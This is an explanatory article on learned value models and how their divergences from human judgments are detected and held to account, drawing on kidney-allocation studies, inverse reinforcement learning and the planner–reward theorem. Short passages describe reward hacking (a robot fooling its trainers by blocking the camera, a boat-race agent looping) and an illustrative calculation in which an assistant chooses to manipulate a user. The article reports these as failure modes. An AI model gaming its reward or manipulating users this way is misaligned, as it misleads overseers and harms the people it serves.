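# Holding a Learned Value Model to Account When It Disagrees with People

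## What is a learned value model, and what does it mean to hold it to account?

A learned value model is a computer system that infers from data what people value and uses this to score or rank options. Engineers build such models because most human goals are hard to write down as rules. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of a robot cleaning a table or scrambling an egg. Anyone can recognise the result, but it is unclear how to express it in terms of the robot's sensor readings. Hand-written goals can also produce unintended behaviour. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) describes a program that learned to maximise its score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners by looping in circles, without ever finishing the race.

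Learning the goal from people avoids some of this, but the model may then rank options differently from the people it serves. Any such difference is a divergence, regardless of who is mistaken. (Saying that the model "prefers" an option means only that it scores the option higher or picks it more often, and implies nothing about whether it has an inner life.) Someone then has to work out whether the model is wrong about what people want or the people have misjudged the matter, and someone has to be able to act on the answer.

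### Where the scores come from

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program receives a numerical reward for what it does and learns by trial and error to earn as much as it can. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) defines the inverse task as finding the reward function that best explains what an expert did, given a description of the expert's situation and of how actions change it. For instance, the method would turn a hospital committee's past kidney allocations into a function that scores patients.

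Many functions will fit, though. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) calls the problem inherently ill-posed, because several reward functions can make the same behaviour optimal. If the committee always chose the younger patient, its record fits a reward for youth, but it fits a reward for expected years of life gained just as well. Even a function that gives every outcome the same reward fits, since under it any behaviour is optimal. (Some researchers conclude that no amount of behaviour can settle what people value.)

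A reward model learns from comparisons. Christiano and colleagues showed people pairs of video clips, one or two seconds long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game, and asked which clip they preferred. A neural network learned to score the clips so that the ones people chose tended to score higher, and a second program trained to maximise that score. About an hour of human time was enough to teach novel behaviours such as a backflip. Developers have since used the same method on language models, with written answers in place of clips. Christiano and colleagues dropped every pair that a person had marked as impossible to compare, so the reward model got no information about which choices people found undecidable.

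A language model can also have a ranking of outcomes that nobody set out to train. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) drew pairs from a list of 500 written outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and AIs gaining the legal right to own property, and asked 23 language models to choose between them. They repeated the questions, swapped the order of the options, and fitted a utility function, which assigns numbers to outcomes so as to reproduce the choices as closely as possible. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which the model preferred x to y, y to z and z to x. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in these models in a meaningful sense. The low rate of cycles supports the narrower claim that the models' answers are orderly enough for a set of scores to summarise them. It does not show whether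 the same ranking guides what a model does in the middle of a task.

Mazeika and colleagues also warn against confusing a reward model with the values of the language model it helps train. A company can therefore have two value models, the reward model and the finished assistant, which may disagree with each other and with the public.

### One kidney, 100 raters

Kidney allocation is a useful test case because researchers have fitted such models to it. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, recruited 289 people online and asked each to decide between all 28 pairings of eight fictional patients. The patients were 30 or 70 years old, drank rarely or heavily before their diagnosis, and either had no other major health problem or had skin cancer in remission. To turn the 8,092 comparisons into scores, the researchers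 used the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of contests that Christiano and colleagues also used. In the form common for reward models it reads:

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two options. The probability depends only on the gap between them, so adding 5 to both scores doesn't change it, and a gap of zero gives 50%. Freedman and colleagues write the probability as p_A/(p_A + p_B), which is the same formula with p equal to exp(r). Chess Elo ratings work on the same principle.

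In a simpler case, one kidney is available, and 100 raters (the people whose choices supply the data) each choose between patient A and patient B. Seventy choose A. Solving the formula for the gap gives r_A − r_B = ln(0.70/0.30), or about 0.85. If the trained reward model instead scores B higher by 0.40, it predicts that only 1/(1 + exp(0.40)), or about 40%, of people will choose A.

Training is supposed to prevent this. The usual penalty for each rater is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to that rater's choice. On these 100 choices, the penalty averages 0.79 when the model predicts 40% for A and 0.61, its minimum, when the model predicts 70%. But the model uses the same parameters for every patient, so a better fit on other pairs can outweigh a large error on this one. In a small example from Freedman and colleagues with three patients, 63 of 100 people pick a over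 b, 72 pick a over c, and 58 pick b over c. The best-fitting scores predict 64, 71 and 59. The predictions depend only on the gaps between scores, and three scores have only two independent gaps, which cannot match these three fractions exactly. Errors of about a point are therefore expected with this method. A thirty-point error that also reverses the order needs another explanation, perhaps too little relevant data, or a fact about the patients that the raters saw and the model did not receive.

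The 0.85 measures how lopsided the raters' choices were, not how much more A's life matters than B's. In the real survey, the top patient profile's score (in the p form) was more than four times the runner-up's, but Freedman and colleagues caution that this does not make saving the first patient four times as important. The 0.85 also depends on an assumption about human error. Christiano and colleagues assumed that a person answers at random 10% of the time. On that assumption, ten of the 100 raters were guessing and five of those picked A by luck, which leaves 65 of the other 90 choosing A on purpose. The same answers then give a gap of 0.96.

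### A wrong prediction or a different preference

People can read the model's score in favour of B as a forecast of the raters' views or as a recommendation to give B the kidney. Counting the raters shows that the forecast is false. The recommendation is harder to refute, because the count shows only what 100 people think. Gabriel uses the distinction between facts and values to make the general point that what people choose or believe does not settle what ought to happen, since they could be mistaken.

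A reward model is trained only to forecast people's judgments, so it seems reasonable to treat its disagreement with them as a bad forecast until somebody produces evidence of something more. Its scores become recommendations when somebody uses them to make a decision, and how they are used matters a good deal. Freedman and colleagues used their scores only to break ties between equally large sets of transplants, but in five-year simulations the patients with the highest-scoring profile still got a match nearly twice as often as those with the lowest. They do not advocate using these weights in a real exchange, where medical experts, patients and other stakeholders would need to help set them.

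A system can also disagree with people when its forecast of their judgments is correct. Suppose engineers repair the forecast, so that the model correctly predicts that 70% of raters favor A, but the hospital's system still picks B because its designers added a bonus for the expected life of the transplant. Asking another thousand people would not remove this disagreement, because it comes from the bonus rather than from an error about the raters.

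With language models, it is harder to separate a prediction of what people would choose from a judgement about what should happen. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) gave several models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, questions about kidney patients from a survey of people. The models mostly matched the human majority on age and drinking. But when two patients differed only in how many family members depended on them, Claude 3.5 Haiku chose the patient with fewer dependents, against the majority. Dickerson and colleagues think this is more than a failure to predict the majority, and that different systems encode different assumptions about which social facts should count in a life-and-death decision. They may be right, but the models gave choices rather than predictions, so the result doesn't show whether Claude 3.5 Haiku would have predicted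 the majority correctly. A first step would be to ask a model separately what most people would choose and what should happen.

The judgments that the model forecasts can also change. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 members of the public about who should receive a kidney. Four changed their opinions during the interview, and six expressed uncertainty or a lack of confidence in their judgments. A model fitted to what people said in the opening minutes could therefore be wrong about their views by the end of the interview.

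### What accountability asks for

Political scientists developed the idea of accountability largely for officials and public bodies. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens describes a relationship in which an actor has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes Olsen, who says that accountability involves establishing the facts, applying normative standards to them, and having the capability to sanction what was wrong. Holding a value model to account therefore requires an account of the decision, a standard to judge it by, and consequences or correction.

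In the kidney case, an account would cover the raters' choices, the two scores, the patient details that led to the gap of 0.40, and the rule that turned scores into an allocation. This information is available only if somebody recorded it, which is why Kroll (2020), in *Accountability in Computer Systems*, treats record-keeping as the practical core of accountability.

The standard is less straightforward. Kroll notes that calling a computer system "correct" can mean that it follows the rules people laid down for it, or that those were the right rules. If the rule was to reproduce the raters' preferences, a spreadsheet can show that the model fails by thirty points, but it can't show whether a hospital should have adopted that rule.

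Consequences might mean retraining the model, overruling it, or withdrawing it from use. But if B already has the kidney, a better model won't help A, so redress for A has to come from people.

That is one reason to keep the model's accountability separate from that of the people who build and use it. A model cannot owe anybody an explanation as an official does. Lechterman (2021), in *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance*, summarises Floridi and Sanders's argument that an artificial agent can still be accountable without being responsible, because people can sanction it by modifying or deleting it. This is a thin sense of accountability, closer to recalling a faulty product than to disciplining an employee, and it leaves out apology, blame and damages. For those, Kroll looks to the system's creators, operators and controllers. They can be answerable without having done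 anything blameworthy, since, as Lechterman reports from Nissenbaum's work, a person can be accountable for what a subordinate, a pet or a technological artefact has caused.

Correcting the model and getting answers from its makers can come apart. A company could retrain quietly and never explain itself, or publish thorough documentation and leave the fault in place. It also matters who is asking. Lechterman cites a finding by Grant and Keohane that the World Bank was remarkably accountable to the governments that authorise it and remarkably unaccountable to the people its decisions affect. A kidney model could satisfy the hospital that bought it while patients had no means of questioning it at all. (Where so many people and machines contributed that nobody seems answerable, philosophers speak of a responsibility gap.)

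### Why builders cannot wait for moral theory

Accountability needs a standard from elsewhere. Lechterman argues that its main purpose is to verify compliance with normative principles once people have settled on them, and here they have not. Philosophy does not supply agreed principles either, since philosophers disagree about what kind of thing a moral truth would be, or whether there are any. Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks or feels. Anti-realism denies that there are such independent truths. Some anti-realists think moral judgments express attitudes, others that they reflect conventions, and others that they are all false. Constructivism holds that moral questions have correct answers, and that these are correct because suitably placed people would reach them by the right kind of reasoning or agreement. Some philosophers count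 it as a form of anti-realism.

What a disagreement between the model and the raters means depends on which of these views you hold. A realist thinks all 100 raters could be wrong about the kidney, and so could the model. An anti-realist thinks there is no independent fact for either to be wrong about, though either might still be confused or misinformed about the patients. A constructivist would ask how the raters arrived at their 70 votes and whether they would have voted differently if they had reasoned better.

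Gabriel still thinks the dispute has limited significance for builders. In practice, they can only align a system with somebody's beliefs about value, not with value itself, whether or not there are moral facts for those beliefs to track. He argues that even if a philosopher found the true moral theory, there would be no reliable way to convince everyone else by evidence and reason, and building it into powerful systems anyway would impose it on people who reasonably reject it. The argument is strong on what builders can put into a system today, but weaker as a reason to set metaethics aside when judging a divergence, because realists and many anti-realists disagree about whether a unanimous public can be mistaken.

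The practical reason not to wait for the philosophical questions to be resolved is that the decisions are being made anyway. Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021) point out in *The Challenge of Value Alignment* that, whatever one's metaethics, any technology used at scale affects the balance of possible outcomes. In kidney exchange, an engineer who declines to score patients has still built a system that breaks ties between them, and Freedman and colleagues observe that in the standard algorithm, which patient is chosen then depends on details of the solver. Anthropic takes a similar view in *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the character and conduct the company wants from its Claude models. In a passage quoted by the blogger thezvi in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, Anthropic says that people do not have to resolve these philosophical questions before trying to be ethical,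 and that it hopes the same is true of Claude.

Gabriel and Ghazavi argue that because no technology is neutral, designers have a responsibility to guard against moral error. They concede in a footnote that this assumes moral error exists, which some anti-realists dispute. An engineer who agrees with those anti-realists would need another reason to care when the model disagrees with people, such as the law, what the hospital promised its patients, or what the people on the waiting list are willing to accept.

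## Is there a set of human values for the model to get wrong?

Calling a value model wrong about what people want assumes that they want something definite. Whether they do is a separate question from whether moral truths exist. You could deny that there are moral facts and still think it a fact that your neighbour would rather have cake than salad. But a model can infer what she values only from her choices and perhaps her words, and the same evidence can support several answers, some of them opposites.

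### Planners and rewards

The best-known result on this problem comes from Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They explain behaviour by two things together. The reward function R gives each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1, and represents what the person wants. The planner p is whatever turns those wants into actions, including the person's skill, biases and lapses. It takes a reward function as input and produces a policy, which is a complete description of what the person would do in every situation. If π is the person's actual policy, a pair (p, R) fits the behaviour when

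p(R) = π

Any method that infers values from choices has to assume something about the planner. In the kidney example, assuming that some raters guess was enough to widen the gap between the two patients.

Armstrong and Mindermann assume an observer that knows the person's policy π perfectly, so it can predict everything the person will do and has nothing more to learn by watching. The observer still cannot recover the reward function R, because for any policy and any reward function there is a planner that produces that policy from that reward. The proof takes one line, which is to choose the planner that produces π whatever reward it is given.

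This ambiguity is harder to resolve than the one about the committee that always gave the kidney to the younger patient. If the committee were perfectly rational, researchers could distinguish a preference for younger patients from a concern for years of life by observing its choices in enough different settings. When the planner is also unknown, observing more settings does not necessarily help.

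### Eight cakes in ten lunches

Suppose that Ana chooses between cake and salad every day and picks cake 8 times in 10. In the formula for reward models, the score gap that predicts 80% is ln(0.80/0.20), or about 1.39. But the formula assumes a planner that usually picks the higher-scoring dish. If Ana's planner usually picks the lower-scoring dish, a gap of −1.39 also gives 80%. Or the planner might ignore the scores and reach for cake four days out of five from habit. (The theorem is about policies without chance, but Armstrong and Mindermann note that their setting can also represent pseudo-random ones, which would cover Ana.)

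| Reading of Ana | Cake score minus salad score | How she chooses | Chance of cake | A model that recommends salad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likes cake, mostly rational | 1.39 | Usually takes the higher-scoring dish | 80% | has her preference backwards |
| Likes salad, systematically mistaken | −1.39 | Usually takes the lower-scoring dish | 80% | is right about her preference, and her choices are the mistake |
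| No preference, habit | 0 | Takes cake four days in five, whatever the scores | 80% | has no preference to get right or wrong |

Another 10,000 lunches at the same rate would not rule out any of the three readings. A model that predicts she will have salad tomorrow is probably wrong on all three, but a model that recommends salad is wrong about her preference on only one.

A milder version of the second reading is more believable, since hardly anybody reliably picks the worse of two dishes. Perhaps the cake is beside the till, and Ana, who is hungry and in a hurry, grabs it although she would rather eat salad. If g is the true value of cake to her minus that of salad, a pull of 1.39 − g towards the cake gives the same 80%. She could prefer salad by one point and feel a pull of 2.39, or prefer it by ten and feel a pull of 11.39.

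The staff move the cake to a back shelf, and Ana now picks it only 3 times in 10. This does not settle the question, because two explanations fit her choices before and after the move equally well. The more natural one is that she prefers salad by 0.85 and that the place beside the till added 2.23 in favour of cake. The other is that she makes no systematic mistakes and simply likes cake from beside the till more than cake from a back shelf. Most people would dismiss the second explanation, probably rightly, but they would be relying on a belief about what it makes sense to want, which does not come from her choices.

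### Why the simplest explanation does not help

Scientists often break ties like this by preferring the simpler explanation, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of the planner and reward together by their Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces them. The following argument gives reason to doubt that "likes cake, sometimes slips" is shorter than its contrived rivals.

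1. Any pair that fits is already a recipe for the policy, because running the planner on the reward produces it. The shortest program for the policy is therefore at most slightly longer than the shortest program for any fitting pair.
2. Three strange pairs need only a few extra lines once the policy is available. One combines a reward of zero everywhere with a planner that always produces the policy, as in Ana's habit. Another gives a reward of 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else, with a planner that takes the highest immediate reward. On this account Ana wanted cake on exactly the days she ate it. The last of them puts a minus sign in front of both parts of that pair.
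3. Each strange pair is therefore within a small constant of the shortest pair that fits.
4. Any pair (p, R) also has a mirror image (−p, −R), where −p does with a reward what p would do with its negative. The minus signs cancel, so the behaviour is the same, and they take almost no space to write.

For instance, if the shortest fitting pair took a million bits and the conversion took 200, a strange pair would take at most 1,000,200 bits. The mirror image is more worrying for a value model, since we cannot use simplicity to distinguish Ana's values from their exact opposite.

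Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible explanation is longer than the strange ones, so that Occam's razor would favour the strange ones. A sensible account of a person has to describe her errors in detail. In experiments on anchoring, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. A full account would have to give the size of this effect for each person and explain why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgments of what counts as an error also vary between cultures, and even within one person over time, so the policy alone may not determine them. The conjecture is plausible, but the result does not depend on it, because a tie in length is enough to stop simplicity from picking out the right pair.

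The proof depends on the programming language, because somebody could design one in which the sensible pair is a single symbol and everything else is enormously long. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict the result to languages in which the conversions in steps 1, 2 and 4 are short, which seems fair for ordinary languages. Counting a program's running time as well as its length still does not favor the sensible pair. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward does not help either, because each strange pair has one part that is trivially simple. A rule that the two parts must be about equally complex would exclude these three pairs, but should allow others that split the complexity more evenly.

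A system that knows nothing about R also cannot rule out large mistakes by choosing cautiously. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Everitt and colleagues about regret, the amount by which a choice falls short of the best available one. Whatever the system does, its regret under some possible reward function is at least half the maximum. If Ana's favourite dish is worth 1 and the other −1, an assistant that always serves the wrong one has a regret of 2. Tossing a coin each day gives an average regret of 1 whichever dish she prefers, and no other plan can guarantee less.

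### What could break the tie

Looking at how a person makes decisions might help identify their values. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker. She has a full house and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and think her cards will win. Or she may want Bob himself, hope to flatter him by losing, and judge from his confident play that he has the better hand. She calls in both cases, but she decides differently. In the first, she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above half, while in the second, she estimates it from Bob's manner and calls if it is below half.

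The difference is obvious in the written program because the programmer gave the variables helpful names. A brain has no such labels, so a scientist would have to decide which activity represents the chance of winning and which represents the hope of winning.

Even a complete and labelled program can leave the question open. *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, an earlier post by Armstrong, describes an agent, H, that keeps pressing one button until an outsider presses X, and then switches to another button. X might equally be coercive brain surgery that keeps H from what it wants, a release from annoying social obligations, or a change in which button gives H pleasure. A commenter answered that H has no values at all, any more than a pen has values because its tip retracts when a button is pressed. That seems right about H, but Armstrong replied that many of the values people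 have not examined much are similar, because they shift in response to things that may or may not be relevant to value.

Asking Ana is the obvious remedy and a good one in practice, but within the theorem her answer is just more behaviour for a planner to explain. Armstrong and Mindermann add that people's assessments of their own values shift with details as trivial as the order of the questions.

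Yet people judge each other's wants all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann take this as evidence that people share "normative assumptions" about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that these assumptions do not come from observation alone. One commenter on Armstrong's post proposed such an assumption, that people learn from experience, so their later choices are better evidence of what they want than their earlier ones. If a toddler at first eats a cricket and leaves a cupcake, but reliably takes the cupcake by the fiftieth trial, the toddler presumably prefers the cupcake. The assumption is sensible in this case, but applying it without exceptions would mean counting a growing addiction as evidence of what a person really likes.

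Every working value model makes assumptions of this sort, whether or not its builders wrote them down. So the claim that the model has Ana's values wrong is incomplete until someone states the assumptions used to determine what her values are. Bad assumptions can also do more harm than open uncertainty, because a model that misrepresents people can assign high confidence to a disastrous decision.

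### Goodhart's law without true values

Goodhart's law is the usual name for what goes wrong when people rely too heavily on a measure. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, describe cases in which people use a metric to improve a system until further optimisation is useless or harmful. Applied to value learning, the law becomes a claim about a proxy, the learned scores, and people's true values. Even if the two agree closely in everyday life, a system that maximises the proxy will tend to find unusual situations in which the scores are high and the true value is low. (Goodhart's original formulation is about a statistical regularity that collapses once people use it for control, and does not mention a true goal.)

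In *Reducing Goodhart*, a sequence of five posts, the AI safety researcher Charlie Steiner calls this picture Absolute Goodhart and rejects its assumption that people have true values. Humans are physical systems, and their brains do not contain a list of values to copy out. In a later comment, *I still endorse my Reducing Goodhart sequence*, he repeats that inferring a person's values requires deciding which atoms count as part of the person and what to do when the person says different things at different times. Different decisions give different values, and Steiner thinks no further fact makes one set the real one. If so, we can only compare inferred values with other inferred values.

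He therefore proposes Relative Goodhart, in which hard optimisation makes one way of inferring people's values diverge from the others. Two assistants might agree about Ana's lunch tomorrow even though one assumes she loves cake and the other assumes she eats from habit. If the first takes over her whole diet and serves cake at every meal, it will score very well by its own measure. Under the habit interpretation, she gains nothing, and under an interpretation on which she prefers salad, the result is a disaster. On this view, when a value model disagrees with the public, the model's interpretation of people differs from their own interpretation of themselves.

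Steiner can still call some behaviour bad. In *Goodhart: Endgame*, the last post of the sequence, he describes how people training a robot to pick up a ball were fooled when it merely put its hand between the camera and the ball. On any reasonable interpretation, those people wanted the robot to pick up the ball, so the relative and absolute versions lead to the same verdict in easy cases like this.

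He also counts it as bad behaviour if a system models people in a way they disapprove of, for instance by taking every purchase as proof of what the buyer wants. This makes the standard depend on meta-preferences, which are people's preferences about which of their preferences should count or how others should infer them. A system may also settle a conflict between two reasonable interpretations in a way people dislike. For example, an assistant might choose between the cake reading and the salad reading based on which makes the canteen more profit.

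Another failure on his list is to push the world into conditions where it no longer makes sense to describe people as having preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann's appendix contains a calculation that shows why a system might do something close to this. Suppose that an assistant can leave Ana alone, which is worth 8 points by her ordinary values, or use manipulation to make her pursue some new goal. It is 99% sure that her ordinary values are still the right measure after the manipulation, in which case the result is worth only 4. But it gives a 1% chance to the idea that the new goal is then what she truly values, and the new goal is so easy to satisfy that success would be worth 500. The expected value of manipulation is 0.99 × 4 + 0.01 × 500, or 8.96, so the assistant manipulates her. (The numbers are only an illustration.)

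A believer in true values would call this a bad bet on an unlikely hypothesis. Steiner instead thinks that the notion of preference itself breaks down in the strange situations where models of our preferences diverge, and he denies that any wonderful outcome is to be found there. He wants systems to be conservative about entering such situations. One reader objected that sometimes every option is unfamiliar, especially if people want AI to invent new technologies. This objection is serious, because a system that may act only where all the interpretations agree might be unable to do much that is new.

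The relative version also needs a way to tell reasonable interpretations from unreasonable ones. Otherwise, the interpretation that Ana always wants the opposite of what she picks would count as a rival, and every system would fail by comparison with it. Steiner proposes learning how people want others to model them, which already requires some model of people. He admits that this is circular and finds it acceptable. His approach still relies on normative assumptions, but it makes it easier to see where they enter.

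### Discovered or defined

A commenter on Steiner's opening post objected that the choices he lists make it hard to find the best description of a person's values but don't show that no good description exists. The commenter added that Goodhart arguments don't depend on the existence of true values. They show that optimising a proxy is dangerous even in the best case, where true values exist, and the problem can hardly be easier if there are none. Steiner replied that he was mainly arguing against the naive picture in which each person has a utility function and we judge the system against it.

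The commenter has a point, and it also applies to the planner–reward theorem. The theorem limits what an observer can learn from behaviour, but people can have a definite property that their behaviour does not reveal. On the commenter's view, a divergence between the model and people may be a real error relative to a best description that nobody has found. Nobody could then say how large the error was, which is a problem for accountability.

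Armstrong's *Learning values, or defining them?* illustrates the choice with two questions: whether there is a teapot between the orbits of Earth and Mars, and who won the 1986 World Cup match between England and Argentina, in which Maradona scored with his hand. The teapot is either there or it isn't, though nobody has searched the solar system closely enough to be certain. Everybody already has the relevant facts about the match. The referee allowed the goal and Argentina went through, but the handball was against the rules. The remaining dispute is about what to count as winning.

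Armstrong thinks that inferring values is usually more like the football question. A researcher who believes in a true reward will respond to each fault in a procedure by trying to make it converge better on that reward. Armstrong would rather ask whether the procedure is a good definition of human values for the purpose at hand. A divergence is then a reason to re-examine the definition, much as the handball might lead officials to reconsider whether the referee's word should be final. This is good advice for engineers, who have no independent access to the true reward. But a definition can be good or bad for a purpose only if somebody already cares about the purpose, so some human values must exist before anyone defines them.

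People sometimes talk as if they had discovered what they value. In *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*, Wentworth and Lorell describe somebody who thinks she values power even if gaining it does others some harm. When the moment comes, she is more squeamish about harming them than she expected, and she realises that she would have felt this way all along. Only her beliefs about her values changed. Wentworth and Lorell propose that people learn about their values from reward signals in the brain, much as they learn about anything else from evidence.

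Wentworth and Lorell compare a person's values, which they do not think exist as a physical object, to a strange object in a computer-generated video. The object in the video does not exist either, but a viewer can learn about it and predict that a shiny spot will still be there later, because the images fit together as views of a single thing. In the same way, they consider a person's values real to the extent that one consistent valuation compactly summarises the reward signals. They accept that this is an empirical claim, so the sceptic is right if the signals turn out to have no such summary.

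Where the claim holds, Ana's opinion and the model's scores are two estimates of the same thing, and either may be closer. Suppose that she eats salad for a month and comes to like it. If she would have liked it all along, the model was right on the first day. If a month of salad changed her tastes, it was wrong on the first day and has since become right. (Wentworth and Lorell treat ageing and pregnancy as real changes of values.)

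The hard cases are those in which somebody has to decide which signals to trust. Wentworth and Lorell regard a drug rush as interference with the signal, like half the television screen suddenly turning blue. A commenter pointed out that some people say they love the drug, and that they could equally well understand themselves that way. Compactness also closely resembles Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann proved their result for behaviour, so it does not refute a claim about signals inside the brain, but it raises the question of whether the most compact summary of those signals would be unique, or would match what people mean by their values.

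The philosopher de Font-Reaulx (2025) takes a more straightforward realist view in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, treating values as psychological facts. On his account, a value pairs an outcome with a number for how the person would judge that outcome if they encountered it. People can therefore value things they have never thought about. For example, he values not having a scorpion in his bedroom, though he has never had to run away from one. On this view, the model is wrong if it assigns Ana a different number from the one her own judgment would give, even if none of her choices has ever revealed the mistake.

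De Font-Reaulx accepts that behaviour leaves values underdetermined. If Ben takes a can of anchovies from the shelf, he may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and have misread the label. Prior evidence that he hates anchovies makes the second explanation more likely. De Font-Reaulx's own proposal is to infer values from other values as well as from actions. Miriam values a flu vaccination because she values not having the flu. If having the flu is worth −100 to her and avoiding it 0, and she believes that the vaccine cuts her risk from 10% to 4%, its value to her is

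(−100 × 0.04) − (−100 × 0.10) = 6

A model that knows the first value and her beliefs can work out the second, and one that sees her get the vaccine can reason in the other direction. In Ana's case, if she also walks to work and reads food labels, the model has some evidence that she cares about her health and would value salad as a means to it. The method assumes that a person's values and actions are related in a roughly rational way, so it breaks Armstrong and Mindermann's tie with an assumption about the planner. That assumption is reasonable for flu vaccines but less safe for lunches chosen in a hurry.

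Even if values are psychological facts, there may be two candidates for the right answer about what a person values. De Font-Reaulx describes a person who values smoking because he falsely believes it hardly affects his health, and who would not smoke otherwise. A model that recommends against cigarettes goes against what he wants now but matches what he would want if he knew the risks. Both are facts about him, and de Font-Reaulx leaves open which an AI should serve.

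## How is a divergence detected, and how large are the ones found?

To find out whether a value model differs from the people it serves, a tester puts chosen questions to the model and compares its answers with those of a particular group of people. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *Value Alignment Verification*, studied how few questions such a test needs and what passing it would prove. They had in mind a short exam, like a driving test, that a person could give to any system and that only systems acting on that person's values would pass. Researchers who compare real language models with people have no such guarantee. The divergences they report range from almost nothing to a reversal of the human majority, depending on the question and sometimes on its wording.

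### A driving test for values

Suppose that an official who allocates kidneys cares about how many decades of life a transplant would add and how many family members depend on the patient. Brown and colleagues assume that values are a weighted sum of features like these. A model's values then come down to two weights, w₁ for each decade and w₂ for each dependent, and it prefers one patient to another when

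w₁ × (difference in decades) + w₂ × (difference in dependents) > 0

Each choice the official makes rules out some weights. Say she picks a patient who would gain three more decades of life than the alternative but has one fewer dependent, a difference of (3, −1). In a second case, she picks a patient who would gain one decade less but has two more dependents, a difference of (−1, 2). A model with weights (1, 1) scores these choices 3 − 1 = 2 and −1 + 2 = 1. Both scores are positive, so the model matches both choices. A model with weights (1, 0.4) scores them 2.6 and −0.2. It fails to match the second choice because its weights make each dependent worth only four years of life, so two dependents don't make up for the lost decade.

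If we plot the possible weights as points on a plane, each choice rules out the points on one side of a line through the origin. The two choices together leave a wedge where w₂ is more than half of w₁ and less than three times w₁. With more features, the wedge becomes a many-sided region, which Brown and colleagues call the aligned reward polytope.

Some questions add nothing to the test. If the official also picks a patient with two more decades and one more dependent, every model that passed the earlier questions will rank that patient higher too, because (2, 1) is the sum of (3, −1) and (−1, 2). Brown and colleagues drop such questions to keep tests short. In a simulated driving task, one test that classified every system correctly used six of the 100 choices they had collected.

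The weighted difference has to be greater than zero. A model that gives every patient the same score gets exactly zero on each question, so it fails. If ties counted as agreement, it would pass even though it could give the kidney to anyone. The same problem arises in inverse reinforcement learning, where a constant reward fits any behaviour.

Two models can pass the same short test and still disagree about a new case. The weights (1, 0.6) and (1, 2.9) both lie inside the wedge. Suppose a new patient would gain two more decades than the alternative and has one dependent fewer. The first model gets 2 − 0.6 = 1.4 and picks this patient, while the second gets 2 − 2.9 = −0.9 and does not. Brown and colleagues' full test avoids this problem by covering every comparison between a best action and a worse one in a given environment. A pass therefore guarantees good behaviour in that environment,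 but not in a hospital with different patients.

The guarantee also requires the system to choose rationally by its own weights and to use the same features as the person. If a model had a hidden third weight, on postcode, comparisons between patients from the same postcode would not reveal it. Brown and colleagues also take the person's reward function as the ground truth, so a failed test shows that the system and the person differ, but not which of them is mistaken. The planner–reward problem suggests that the person may have no definite reward function, in which case it is unclear what the test compares the system with.

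A tester who sees only a system's behavior cannot verify exact agreement by asking a finite number of questions. The proof uses a system that answers at random. It has a 1 in 1,024 chance of answering ten two-option questions correctly, and adding questions lowers that chance but never to zero. The result applies to most language models in practice because their answers are partly random and nobody can read a list of value weights from their parameters.

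Brown and colleagues also prove that a tester who could build any environment and see everything the system would do there would need only two environments to check approximate agreement across infinitely many others with the same possible outcomes. The method compares each outcome with two gambles. Suppose that the official rates an outcome at 0.6, on a scale from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best. The system must prefer that outcome to a gamble with a 55% chance of the best and a 45% chance of the worst, but prefer the gamble if the chance of the best rises to 65%. These answers put the system's own rating between 0.55 and 0.65. One environment offers the less attractive gamble for every outcome and the other offers the more attractive one, so the two environments contain a large number of decisions.

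In the driving task, the best tests reached 100% accuracy when a computer with a known reward function made the choices in place of a person. Accuracy was 72% in a pilot with real people. The drop might come from people's inconsistency or from values that no weighted sum of the chosen features can express, but the pilot was too limited to determine which.

### Kidney patients, easy and hard

Dickerson and colleagues used a simpler method in their kidney study. They gave each language model the same 14 pairs of patients 60 times. In nine pairs the patients differed in only one respect, and the other five required a trade-off. The models' answers varied much less than people's. Among people, 17.31% of answers went against the group's most common choice, compared with 0.24% (Llama 3.3 70B) to 6.19% (Claude 3.5 Haiku) among the models.

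These percentages measure how much each model's answers vary from its own usual answer, not how often it disagrees with people. A model could therefore score close to zero and still choose the patient whom most people reject.

Dickerson and colleagues defend comparing 60 answers from one model with answers from many different people. They argue that a hospital using such a system would ask a single model repeatedly, so patients would face the spread of its answers. This is a fair point about influence, because if 30% of the public would favour patient B and the system picks A every time, the minority has no effect on any decision. But a hospital might have good reasons to want like cases treated alike, and in that case consistency is not a fault in itself.

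Larger differences appeared when the models had to weigh one feature against another. Dickerson and colleagues reused the eight patient profiles from the earlier survey of 289 people and ran each model 30 times. Every model agreed with people about the two best and the two worst profiles. In the middle of the ranking, people generally gave youth more weight than light drinking, while many models did the reverse. The two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, regardless of drinking or health, whereas people sometimes passed over a young patient who drank heavily and had had cancer. In the terms of the driving test, the models' weights had the right signs, but their ratios differed from people's.

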